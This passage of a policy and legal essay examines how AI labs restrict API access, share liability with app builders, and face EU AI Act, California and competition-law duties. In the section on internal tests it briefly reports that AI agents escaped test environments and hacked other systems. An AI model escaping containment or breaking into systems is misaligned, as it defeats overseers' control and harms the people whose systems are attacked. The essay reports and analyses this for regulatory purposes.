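However, the ban follows the labs' commercial interests more closely than it follows the danger. OpenAI doesn't let a competitor train a substitute on its outputs, however good the competitor's safeguards are. If missing safeguards were the only problem, OpenAI could let customers train any model with safeguards in proportion to its risks, the standard it states at the start of the clause.

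OpenAI could answer that it has no practical way to inspect other companies' safeguards, and that whether a model could substitute for its own is a workable test of whether that model is dangerous. A model that could replace GPT-6 would have to be very capable, whereas one that only sorts customer complaints is no threat to OpenAI or anyone else. This defence is reasonable, but it works only because the most dangerous models and the strongest competitors are largely the same. Because of that overlap, we can't tell from the clause whether OpenAI meant to restrict dangerous models or competing ones.

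The labs' own conduct is also inconclusive. In 2024 OpenAI introduced a service that helped API customers train its smaller models on the outputs of its larger ones. The resulting models stayed on OpenAI's platform, where its safeguards applied and customers had to keep paying OpenAI. When it released open-weight models in 2025, it gave up control over the safeguards around them, but it first tested how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them to do harm. So OpenAI sometimes assesses a model's risk directly, at least when the model is its own.

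xAI's conduct is harder to defend. According to OpenAI, xAI has terms similar to the ones it broke. If so, xAI trained its model in a way that it forbids its own customers to use on Grok.

Labs can enforce these clauses without cutting a rival off completely. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff used Claude's coding tools, which Anthropic called a breach of its terms. Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI replied that testing other labs' models was normal in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

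### Approval for routers and resellers

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models. The rule covers model routers, which forward each request to one of several labs' models, and AI gateways, which companies use to manage their traffic to those models. An app that only uses an OpenAI model for its own features doesn't need this approval.

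According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved companies must have protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement with other services. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese business article, explains that this coordination should keep someone banned by one router from returning through another.

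OpenAI has a good safety reason to refuse or delay access for routers. If a startup misuses the API, OpenAI can cancel its key. But a router may send requests from thousands of strangers through a single account, and OpenAI can't ban one of them without the router's help.

Some resellers also mislead their customers. Huxiu cites an audit in which resold models scored up to 47% lower than the official API, and about 46% of identity tests failed to confirm that the model was the one advertised. Safety tests of the official model are of little use to customers who unknowingly get a different one.

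The article also gives a commercial explanation. Some resellers get their access from pools of cheap accounts and charge between 5% and 30% of OpenAI's price, so approval protects OpenAI's revenue. b.ai, a service founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, may suffer. It has more than two million users and attracts them partly by letting them pay anonymously. Huxiu argues that b.ai must either change a great deal or give up OpenAI's models, because it can't easily investigate anonymous users.

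OpenAI has another commercial interest in restricting routers, which make it easy to replace GPT with Claude or Gemini, sometimes by changing one word in a program. Under the new rule, router companies need OpenAI's permission to offer its models. Huxiu expects the review to favour established routers such as OpenRouter, which can afford to comply, so the rule may harm them less than new ones.

The exemption for ordinary apps is evidence that OpenAI did not design the rule to hold back rival apps, because it covers most of the companies that compete with ChatGPT. But it is unclear whether the exemption applies to products such as Grok Build, where users pick a model by name and then work with it inside the app. OpenAI could call that either direct access to the model or a feature of the app.

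OpenAI is less strict with customers that come to it directly. A router must now pass a review before it can forward a toymaker's requests to OpenAI, but the toymaker can still open its own account with a credit card, as PIRG's researchers did. That difference makes more sense if OpenAI is worried about losing track of who is using its models than if it is worried about what those customers are building.

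### Models that reach the lab's own app first

A lab can also delay a new capability for all its API customers. On 2 February 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers who paid $200 a month access to deep research, a tool that searches the web for many minutes and writes a long report. OpenAI kept the underlying model out of the API while it reconsidered how to measure the risk that AI would persuade people of false things. API customers got deep research at the end of June, almost five months after subscribers did.

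An API makes mass persuasion easier. A ChatGPT subscriber had to type in each request and could make only 100 a month at first, whereas a program using the API could have requested thousands of misleading articles overnight. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model was too slow and expensive to be well suited to mass misinformation. It could also have capped API use, as it did in ChatGPT. In April it stopped tracking persuasion in its safety framework and said it would handle the problem through its usage policy and other means. So the concern was probably sincere, but OpenAI had less drastic ways to address it, and in the meantime only ChatGPT offered the feature.

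The delays have since become shorter. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its framework. Paying ChatGPT users could use it in Codex on the first day. GitHub's competing Copilot got it a few days later, and API customers in general got it later that month. GPT-5.5 came out in ChatGPT in April and in the API one day later. OpenAI had said the API needed different safeguards, and a one-day head start gives its own products little commercial advantage.

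OpenAI also limited Codex users by routing suspicious-looking requests to a weaker model and requiring security professionals who needed fuller access to verify their identity. The app and the API therefore had different rules with the same purpose. OpenAI can justify delaying API access while it builds equivalent checks, as long as it does build them, because it often knows less about the person behind an API request than about a ChatGPT user.

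OpenAI applied the same access rule to its own products and its API for GPT-Rosalind, an April 2026 model for life science research. Only approved organisations could use the model in ChatGPT, Codex or the API.

Anthropic went further that month with Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws. It didn't release the model to the public in either the Claude app or the API. Instead it gave access to about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers did. These included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell AI models or apps that compete with Anthropic's.

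Claude subscribers therefore had the same limit as API customers, and some of Anthropic's largest competitors had access that its own subscribers lacked. This is hard to explain as an attempt to favour the Claude app. But Anthropic's staff had been using the model since February, so the company could benefit from it in its own work. A lab can thus treat its app and its API customers equally and still keep an advantage as a developer. Howard raised a similar objection to the limits on Claude Fable 5.

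### Signs that separate safety from self-preferencing

Competition lawyers call it self-preferencing when a supplier treats its own product better than competing products that depend on the same supply. A lab's announcement can't show whether it restricted access for safety or to favor its own product, but several signs can make one motive more likely than the other.

One sign is whether the lab wrote the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect. A lab can't easily aim an old rule at a new competitor. But labs write very broad rules, which makes this sign less reliable. OpenAI can refuse access whenever it reasonably considers this necessary to protect its service, its users or other people, which could cover almost any refusal. Its business terms also make the usage policy part of every API customer's contract, so a rule it announced in October could bind existing customers in November.

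Another sign is whether the lab accepts the same limit on its own product. If a capability is too dangerous for a customer's app, the lab should be able to explain why its own app is safer. Sometimes it can, as with Codex. This sign doesn't work for every case, because nobody would expect OpenAI to end its own access to Astra over the risk of breaking its own terms.

For comparison, Anthropic has refused some customers that don't compete with it, at considerable cost. In September 2025 it extended its ban on users in places such as China to companies majority-owned from those places, wherever they operate. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic again clarified which people and businesses these limits cover, effective 12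 November 2026. In February 2026 Anthropic also refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic is therefore willing to lose money over some of its restrictions, but this doesn't prove that safety is its real reason for the restrictions that earn it money.

Finally, if a narrower measure, such as a usage cap or an identity check, would have dealt with the danger, the danger does not explain why the lab refused access completely.

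| Case | Did the rule exist beforehand? | Did the lab's own product have the same limit? | Were non-competitors treated alike? | Would a narrower measure do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | No published rule is known | No | Probably not; access returned after OpenAI's purchase failed | Anthropic named no danger to reduce |
| Claude subscriptions in other tools | Yes, in Anthropic's consumer terms | No, Claude Code kept the discount | Yes, as far as is known | Probably, such as a cap on heavy use |
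| Cursor | The contract allowed cancellation after a change of owner | No, Codex was to have Astra | Unknown; GitHub Copilot competes with Codex and has had OpenAI's models | Yes, if the December protections work |
| Routers and resellers | Yes, by 30 days | Partly; direct API customers need no such review | Too early to tell | Perhaps, such as mandatory identifiers for end users |
| Deep research | Persuasion was already in OpenAI's framework | No | Yes, all API customers waited | Yes, a usage cap |
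| Claude Mythos Preview | No, Anthropic's safety policy didn't require the limit | Yes in the Claude app, but not for Anthropic's staff | Yes, and some competitors had access | Unclear |
| Ban on training substitutes | Yes | No, OpenAI can train on its own outputs | No, it covers only substitutes | Perhaps, if OpenAI could check other labs' safeguards |

The Mythos Preview decision is the most plausible safety decision, even though no earlier rule required it. The Windsurf decision and the subscription limits look commercial, and Anthropic more or less presented them that way. The other cases are mixed. For Cursor, the most important evidence is the December agreement. If it lets OpenAI check how SpaceX uses the outputs, the August notice looks like part of a hard but honest negotiation over safeguards. If it consists mostly of a higher price and a new promise, OpenAI accepted the kind of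 assurance from SpaceX that it had found worthless in August.

In every case, customers had little chance to appeal. OpenAI lets customers appeal if they think it has enforced its policy wrongly, but it decides the appeals itself. The policy sets no deadline for reviewing a router and no separate procedure for routers that OpenAI rejects. Cursor regained access by negotiating, but it had more than two months' notice, a custom contract and an owner worth over $2 trillion. A small router that OpenAI refuses will have none of these, and it may never learn whether OpenAI objected to its safeguards or its prices.

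## What the law asks of a lab and of a separate app builder

A startup that loses its API access usually can't make the lab reconsider, and a ChatGPT user can't enforce the Model Spec. Courts and regulators can sometimes intervene on their behalf, but how far they can go depends on the contract, the country, and whether one company made both the model and the app.

### Who pays under the contracts

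API contracts make the customer responsible for most of what happens in the finished product. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes customers "solely responsible" for how they use outputs and for checking that the outputs are accurate and appropriate. Customers are also responsible for what end users do in their apps. Google holds developers responsible for generated content even after they share it with someone else. A developer who lets Gemini act by itself, for example to operate a computer, is solely responsible for what it does.

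The contracts also determine who pays if an outsider sues. OpenAI's customers must indemnify it against claims related to their apps, which means covering its legal costs and any damages. If a fifteen-year-old's parents sued OpenAI over the homework app's answer about painkillers, OpenAI could require the startup to pay. OpenAI also indemnifies its customers, but only against intellectual property claims, so a customer whose app repeated the model's dangerous advice would not be covered.

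OpenAI's agreement normally limits what either company can owe the other to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, but the limit doesn't apply to indemnities. A startup that spends $500 a month could recover at most $6,000 if a fault in OpenAI's service damaged its business, but there would be no limit on what it could owe for a lawsuit about its app.

xAI's business contract, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), is stricter. Customers must indemnify the company for any product they build on its API, including when their own end users sue. They must also give end users terms that are "no less protective of SpaceXSI" than its own. The clause doesn't ask for terms that protect the end users.

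Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are milder. Customers must decide whether outputs suit their product and warn users to check facts, but they indemnify Anthropic only for claims about inputs or about uses that break its rules. They are also exempt to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law. A startup that followed the usage policy might therefore not have to indemnify Anthropic. However, almost every answer follows an input, so Anthropic could argue that the clause covers most lawsuits.

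A lab that offers its own app has no API customer to share responsibility with, so it shifts some of that responsibility to the user. Outside Europe, OpenAI provides ChatGPT "as is" and at the user's "sole risk". It limits its liability to what the user paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Users who don't opt out within 30 days must take most disputes to a private arbitrator and give up the right to join a class action. But unlike API customers, individuals don't have to indemnify OpenAI.

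OpenAI accepts more responsibility for the same app in Europe. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises consumers "reasonable skill and care", accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses and lets them sue in their local courts. Consumer law probably explains the difference, since OpenAI still applies the $100 limit to Europeans who use ChatGPT for business. Birhane (2026) still found new concerns about responsibility, liability and rights after examining the terms of six generative AI services from a European consumer's point of view.

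These contracts bind only the people and companies that accept them. A parent who never agreed to OpenAI's terms can still sue OpenAI, and the startup's promise to pay is worth nothing if the startup is bankrupt.

### The EU's duties for models and for apps

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of an AI system (here, the finished app). According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a model is a building block and doesn't count as a system by itself.

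A model provider must document the model, tell app builders what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

App builders don't take on these duties merely by using someone else's model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. But they have duties of their own, such as making sure people know they are talking to an AI. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for grading exams or choosing between job applicants.

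A lab that builds its own app has both sets of duties. The Act calls a company that builds a system around a model a "downstream provider". The definition, reproduced in *Downstream provider* (Sayssa, 2025), includes companies whose model is "provided by themselves and vertically integrated", so OpenAI is its own downstream provider when it makes ChatGPT.

ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* confirms this reading. When a lab puts its own model into an app and releases the app, the model counts as released too, and the model duties apply in addition to the app duties. A recital explains a law and guides judges, but it doesn't create duties by itself.

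| Question | ChatGPT | A startup's app on OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the model duties? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who has the app duties? | OpenAI | The startup |
| Who must receive information about the model? | Regulators who ask for it | Regulators who ask for it, and the startup |
| Who supervises the app? | The EU's AI Office | Usually a national authority |

The Act therefore doesn't exempt labs from the duties of app builders. But a startup can notice and complain when OpenAI's information about a model is incomplete, and no separate company can do that for ChatGPT.

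The amended text of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 25* makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it adapts someone else's general-purpose AI system for a high-risk use. The original provider then has to supply documentation, disclose known failures and allow access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

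That exception matters less for API customers. Another paragraph, which has no such exception, requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access the builder will get. A startup that used GPT to grade exams could therefore ask OpenAI for more help than its standard terms offer. But OpenAI could refuse to let the startup use GPT for grading, because the Act wouldn't oblige it to sell.

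### Two supervisors and a new ban

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office sole power to supervise most apps whose model comes from the same company or corporate group. The AI Office is part of the European Commission and already had sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). National authorities still supervise other companies' apps and businesses that only use a lab's app.

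The AI Office can examine both a lab's model and its app, which should make it harder for the lab to hide a problem between them. A national authority examining a startup's app may have to ask the AI Office about the model. The drawback is that everyone depends on the AI Office to act against the labs. If a German authority is worried about ChatGPT, it must ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

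The Commission can also supervise AI built into very large platforms such as X. It will normally begin with the platform's own risk reports, but X's reports never mentioned Grok.

The same law bans some AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. According to the recitals, the ban covers systems designed for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images because their provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Providers must correct misuse they observe or hear about, including when users bypass the filters.

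The EU ban requires providers, whether xAI or a startup with its own image app, to take precautions, while xAI's usage policy binds only users. But the ban covers only realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, so an edit that put a woman in a bikini could break xAI's policy without breaking the EU ban.

The Commission's enforcement powers and the Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For apps like ChatGPT, the AI Office can also inspect a company's premises, make its promises binding and order it to withdraw the app.

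The AI Office can therefore suspend a lab's app if the lab won't do so itself. But it must respect the lab's procedural rights, so it is unlikely to act as quickly as OpenAI did against FoloToy.

### Whether internal tests count as research

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption covered such tests. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

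The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. This exemption is easy to justify when a lab is just testing an unreleased model. If every test triggered the full set of duties, labs would have to comply before they knew what their models could do.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that the Act can still cover models that labs use internally. Such models are usually part of a larger system with tools and permissions, and Apollo reads recital 97 as treating a model as released once it is integrated into such a system. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but it says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

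Location complicates Apollo's argument. Under the Act, a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is in the EU, so a lab could say that a test in California doesn't qualify. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a closed test becomes a real-world one when the agent gets out of the test environment.

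The exemption seems strongest for a short test of an unreleased model and weakest for a model that lab staff use daily to build products. Even exempt research must follow other EU law, according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, so a lab whose agent broke into someone's computer could still face legal claims.

A startup can also test its app before release without meeting all the Act's duties. But labs would gain more from a broad exemption, because they test new models that no outsider has used, while a startup normally builds on a model that a lab has already released.

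### Raine and Garcia

American families have mostly sued under product liability law, which covers harm from defective products. Two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides show how these cases change when more than one company may be responsible.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. They accuse OpenAI of designing a defective product, failing to warn users, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. In October they also accused OpenAI of deliberately weakening its protections against self-harm.

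According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but ChatGPT never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. OpenAI trained the model, ran the filters and designed the app, so the family doesn't have to work out which company saw the warnings and which could have acted on them.

OpenAI denied responsibility that November in its reply to the lawsuit Adam's parents had brought over his death. It said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. It also argued that he had broken its consumer terms, which require parental permission for minors and tell users not to rely on outputs as their only source of truth. By the end of 2025, no judge or jury had decided whether OpenAI was liable.

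Megan Garcia brought the other case in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died that February after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app from the startup Character Technologies. Her claims against the startup, its two founders and Google included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive practices and wrongful death.

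The founders had developed chatbot technology at Google before they left to start the company. Google later supplied the startup with computing power, and in 2024 licensed its technology and rehired both men. Garcia argued that Google had contributed to a product it knew was dangerous. Google replied that the companies were separate and that it had not designed or managed the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She declined to decide at that stage that the chatbots' output was constitutionally protected speech. She also allowed claims that Google was liable as a component maker and that it had aided the startup's wrongdoing.

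Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible. The judge had ruled only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a case.

Garcia is also an imperfect guide to the homework app, because Character Technologies trained its own model and Google's alleged role went well beyond selling access through an API. American courts generally hold a component's supplier liable if the component is defective or if the supplier played a substantial part in building it into a defective product. If a startup wrote its own instructions for a general-purpose model, OpenAI could argue that the model wasn't defective and that it played no substantial part in building the model into the app. The parents would then have to prove that the model was defective, perhaps without access to OpenAI's internal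 records, and the startup might not have the money to pay them.

The Raines can avoid that argument about suppliers, but they still have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that it contributed to their son's death.

### Whom California's chatbot law binds

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, puts duties on the "operator" of a companion chatbot, meaning whoever makes it available to users in California. The law therefore applies to both a lab that offers a companion chatbot in its own app and a startup that offers one built on a lab's model. A lab that only supplies the model through an API doesn't appear to be an operator.

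The definition covers systems that respond like a human, can meet someone's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Replika and Character.AI clearly fit. ChatGPT probably does too, even though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant, because many people use it for companionship and it can remember earlier conversations. A bot that only handles customer service is exempt, and a narrowly designed homework app might not meet the definition.

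Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and it must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

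The law therefore requires some protections that OpenAI builds into ChatGPT but that OpenAI only recommends to its API customers. It doesn't require the lab to help those customers provide them. A startup using OpenAI's API must detect suicidal messages itself or buy a service that does, while OpenAI can use the systems it already has for ChatGPT. The rules on minors also depend on what the operator knows, so an app that never asks users their age may have fewer duties than one that asks.

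### When favouring one's own app becomes illegal

Safety law doesn't generally stop a lab from treating its own app better than a competitor's. Competition law can, but only if the lab has enough market power. In the EU, a company must be dominant, which the Commission considers unlikely with less than 40% of a market. American courts rarely find monopoly power below 50%. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic had 40% of spending on model APIs in 2025, which would make it a borderline case in the EU and an unlikely one in the US. A regulator might define the market differently, for example by looking only at models for coding.

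In the EU, a company that favors its own products over competitors' (self-preferencing) isn't automatically breaking the law, even if it is dominant. In September 2024, the EU's highest court upheld a €2.4 billion fine against Google for displaying its own shopping service more prominently than competitors' in search results. The court based its decision on the particular circumstances, including Google's power over search traffic, rather than on a general ban.

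A refusal to supply is usually harder to challenge, because a competitor must show that it can't do business without the product. The court relaxed this condition in February 2025, in a case where Google had kept an app for finding charging stations off Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. The court held that a dominant company which opens a platform to outside apps may break the law by excluding one, even if that app could survive elsewhere. It allowed an exception where access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible.

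A lab that sells API access has also opened its technology to outside apps, so if it is dominant, it might have to justify excluding a competitor. It is still uncertain whether judges would extend the ruling to AI models.

A general appeal to safety might not be enough. Hilti, which made nail guns, had tried to stop customers from using competitors' nails and said those nails were dangerous. In 1991 an EU court rejected this defence, saying it was not a dominant company's job to remove products it considered unsafe. Hilti could have complained to the public authorities but hadn't. An AI lab has a better argument than Hilti, because the danger may come from its own model. Its case would still be stronger if it could show that it had applied the same limits to its own app or tried a less drastic measure.

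American law gives labs more freedom. The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its competitors. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski areas ended a profitable joint ticket with its only local competitor and refused to sell it tickets even at full price. Anthropic similarly turned away a paying customer when it stopped supplying Claude to Windsurf, but Anthropic had no monopoly, and a court might accept its business reasons for refusing.

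WhatsApp is a clearer test, although the dispute is about access to users rather than access to a model. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface for businesses to exclude companies whose main product is an AI assistant. Airlines and shops could still use AI to answer their customers. When the change took full effect on 15 January 2026, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were no longer allowed on WhatsApp, but Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, was still available there. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had been using ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

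Meta said that chatbots strained systems designed for businesses to talk to their customers, and that AI companies could reach people through app stores and websites. Italy's competition authority was not persuaded, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the exclusion while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta it intended to impose temporary measures because it thought Meta was probably abusing a dominant position.

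In March, Meta offered to let competing chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year if they paid a fee. This made the price part of the dispute, since a high enough fee can keep competitors out just as a ban would. A lab could similarly keep out competing coding apps by charging them more for its model than it effectively charges its own app.

A case against a lab would be harder to win than the one against Meta. WhatsApp's position in European messaging is much stronger than any lab's position in models. An app builder can often switch to another model, but a chatbot company can't move WhatsApp's users to another messenger. Meta based its defence mainly on the strain on its systems, so the case may not settle how much weight a regulator should give to a lab's safety reasons for excluding a competitor.

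## Whether accountability improves when the model host does not build the app

Competition law may one day force a dominant lab to deal fairly with rival apps, but it wouldn't make the lab's own app safer. Other remedies would change what labs publish, who must follow their rules, and which businesses they may own. The most drastic would stop a company that runs a model from selling apps built on it. Microsoft has run xAI's Grok models for other companies since May 2025, which gives some idea of what a separate host does in practice.

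### Remedies from disclosure to separation

The mildest remedy is for each lab to publish the differences between its own app and its API. A single page could list the filters, age limits, models and forbidden uses for each, with a reason for every difference. A startup would then know which protections it had to build, and Google would have to explain why it lets Gemini help an eight-year-old with homework but doesn't let a startup's app do the same through its API.

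Labs could also publish more about enforcement. The Center for American Progress complained in 2024 that labs explained much less than social networks did about how they investigate violations and when they ban people. Disclosure might lead a lab to drop differences it couldn't justify in public between how it treats its own products and its customers' apps, though it wouldn't force the lab to change anything.

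A lab could go further and hold its own product teams to the policy it sets for customers. The team behind the Claude app would then need a qualified person to review advice about a woman's thyroid tablets, or have to persuade Anthropic to relax the rule for everyone. Either result would be fairer than the current one. But management could waive the rule whenever it became expensive, so someone inside the company would need the power to switch off a feature, or the lab would have to make a public promise that regulators could enforce.

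An independent auditor with access to internal records could check whether the lab kept that promise by comparing how quickly the lab acted on similar breaches in its own app and in customers' apps. Outsiders can't make that comparison now. The Center for American Progress wanted the US government to audit whether labs' APIs met the commitments the labs had made to the White House. It also wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to survey what labs require of their customers. A government auditor would have one advantage over a private one, because a lab that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

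Disclosure, internal rules and audits directly address unequal safety rules. A neutrality rule or separate ownership of the model host and the app addresses the conflict of interest instead, and could leave every app as unsafe as before.

### What the neutrality blueprint would require

Ramzanali and Rajan end their paper with a draft law for the US Congress. It would bar a company that offers a model from making "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between "similarly situated" customers. They took this test from the Communications Act of 1934, which governs telephone companies.

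A startup that complained would have to show that it was similar to the favoured customer in relevant ways, and that the host had no good reason to treat it worse. The draft covers prices, discounts, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to new versions of a model. Hosts could still charge more for a faster service, as long as they didn't use the tiers to discriminate. If a lab released a model to API customers a day after its own app got it, the delay would count as different treatment, but a safety reason could justify it.

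The rule would cover customers that the host owns or has invested in, customers that have invested in the host, and the host's partners. Ramzanali and Rajan give the example of Harvey, a legal startup that uses OpenAI's models and has received money from OpenAI's investment fund. OpenAI has a reason to favour Harvey over other legal startups even though it doesn't run Harvey's app.

The draft would also bar a host from giving its affiliates priority when computing power is scarce, charging customers for switching to another model, or using confidential information about a customer's app to compete with it. The host would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service and on service quality.

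Anthropic's cheap Claude subscriptions would be an early test of the draft, which would bar hosts from giving discounts unfairly. People can use the subscriptions in Claude Code but not in rival tools such as OpenCode. Anthropic could reply that traffic from its own tool is easier to predict and fix. A court would have to decide whether that justified the whole difference in price.

Google's ban on children's apps would be a harder case. A tutoring company that gets its pupils' ages from schools could argue that it supervises children at least as well as Google does in Gemini. But the draft protects "customers", including those "owned or operated by" the host, and Google's own app isn't a customer of Google in the ordinary sense. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly mean to include it, since they describe the principle as covering a provider's "own uses". Congress would need to cover those uses explicitly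 in the law, or labs could avoid the rule by keeping their apps in the same company as the model.

The draft does not specify which agency would enforce the rule, and suggests that states and private companies might also be able to sue. Ramzanali and Rajan also considered an FTC regulation, antitrust lawsuits and a voluntary code. They prefer a law because a regulation would be challenged in court, lawsuits would have to proceed lab by lab, and companies have little reason to limit themselves voluntarily.

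### What a host could still refuse

Under the draft, a host could refuse to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on US sanctions and security lists, and it could obey court orders. Ramzanali and Rajan also want it to remain free to act against fraud, illegal activity and security threats.

The draft doesn't quite achieve this last aim. Its list of exceptions begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to require" a host to do certain things, one of which is to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this means a host doesn't have to protect against such activity, but the drafters evidently meant that it is allowed to. A legislator could easily fix the wording.

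A more serious gap concerns apps that are dangerous but legal. FoloToy's bear wasn't a fraud, and a toy that talks to a child about sex may not break any criminal law. To defend the suspension, OpenAI would have had to argue under the general test that a teddy bear for small children isn't in the same situation as ChatGPT and that cutting it off was reasonable. It would probably have won. But the draft has no separate protection for a host that acts in good faith and turns out to be wrong, so a cautious legal department might want more evidence before letting anyone cancel an API key, and children would keep talking to the bear in the meantime.

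Another clause in the draft could accidentally weaken safeguards. It forbids a host from bundling a model with a product "not required for the provision of" that model. Microsoft included its content filter in the price when it began selling Grok 4, and a customer could argue that this breaks the rule because Grok runs without the filter. Lawmakers should exempt safeguards from the clause.

Neutrality also does not prevent a lab from treating everyone equally badly. xAI would have complied if it had offered its undressing tool to every API customer on the same terms it gave its own users.

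### The case for separating hosts from apps

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) explain in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* why some people prefer separation to neutrality. To enforce neutrality, a regulator must investigate a company's prices and practices, or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report the supplier they depend on. Separation is easier to check because a company breaks the rule simply by being in the forbidden business.

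The proposal to separate model hosting from app building is based on the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, barred American railroads from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake. A railroad that sold no goods of its own had less reason to delay other sellers' shipments.

Narechania and Sitaraman would mainly separate cloud computing from the businesses that depend on it, including models and apps. Google could then no longer own both its cloud and Gemini. They suggest non-discrimination rules for models and APIs, so OpenAI might still keep ChatGPT.

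The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* goes further, listing as one possible form of separation a rule that would keep companies that make foundation models (large, general-purpose models) out of other AI markets. Under that rule, OpenAI would have to sell either ChatGPT or its models. The legal scholar Lina Khan had already argued for separation in the case of large online platforms, which compete with businesses that depend on them and can exploit that position.

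An app is harder to tell apart from a model than cargo is from a railroad. OpenAI sells deep research through its API as well as in ChatGPT, and the tool needs little help from anyone's app. A regulator would have to decide whether it is a model or a product, and would face the same question each time labs moved another feature into the model. These repeated decisions would make the rule less simple.

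Separating model hosting from app building wouldn't end favouritism. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a host with no apps can still choose its customers or charge some of them too much, so they would often combine separation with non-discrimination rules. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC investigation which found that a big cloud company had put its partner, a large AI lab, ahead of a startup in the queue for its best chips.

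The two law professors also think that market structure affects safety. If one company dominates software for diagnosing cancer, it has less reason to pay for better accuracy, because hospitals have no alternative. They don't claim that competition is sure to fix such problems, and it could make some of them worse, since an app that flatters its users may attract more of them than an honest one.

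Narechania and Sitaraman's most useful suggestion for accountability doesn't require breaking up companies. They argue that if the law held cloud companies or model providers liable for what customers did, those companies might have to screen their customers. PIRG's researchers signed up with four labs without answering a serious question about their toy, and screening would have made that harder. It might also make signing up harder for small startups, as the professors acknowledge.

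### Four arrangements compared

Whether separating the model host from the app developer improves accountability depends on who has the relevant information and who has a reason to use it. The table compares the main possibilities.

| Arrangement | Who can see misuse? | Who can stop it? | Who profits if nobody does? | Whom can an injured person hold to account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated lab, such as xAI with Grok | The lab, which has the messages and the account | The lab, unless a court or regulator steps in | The lab | The lab |
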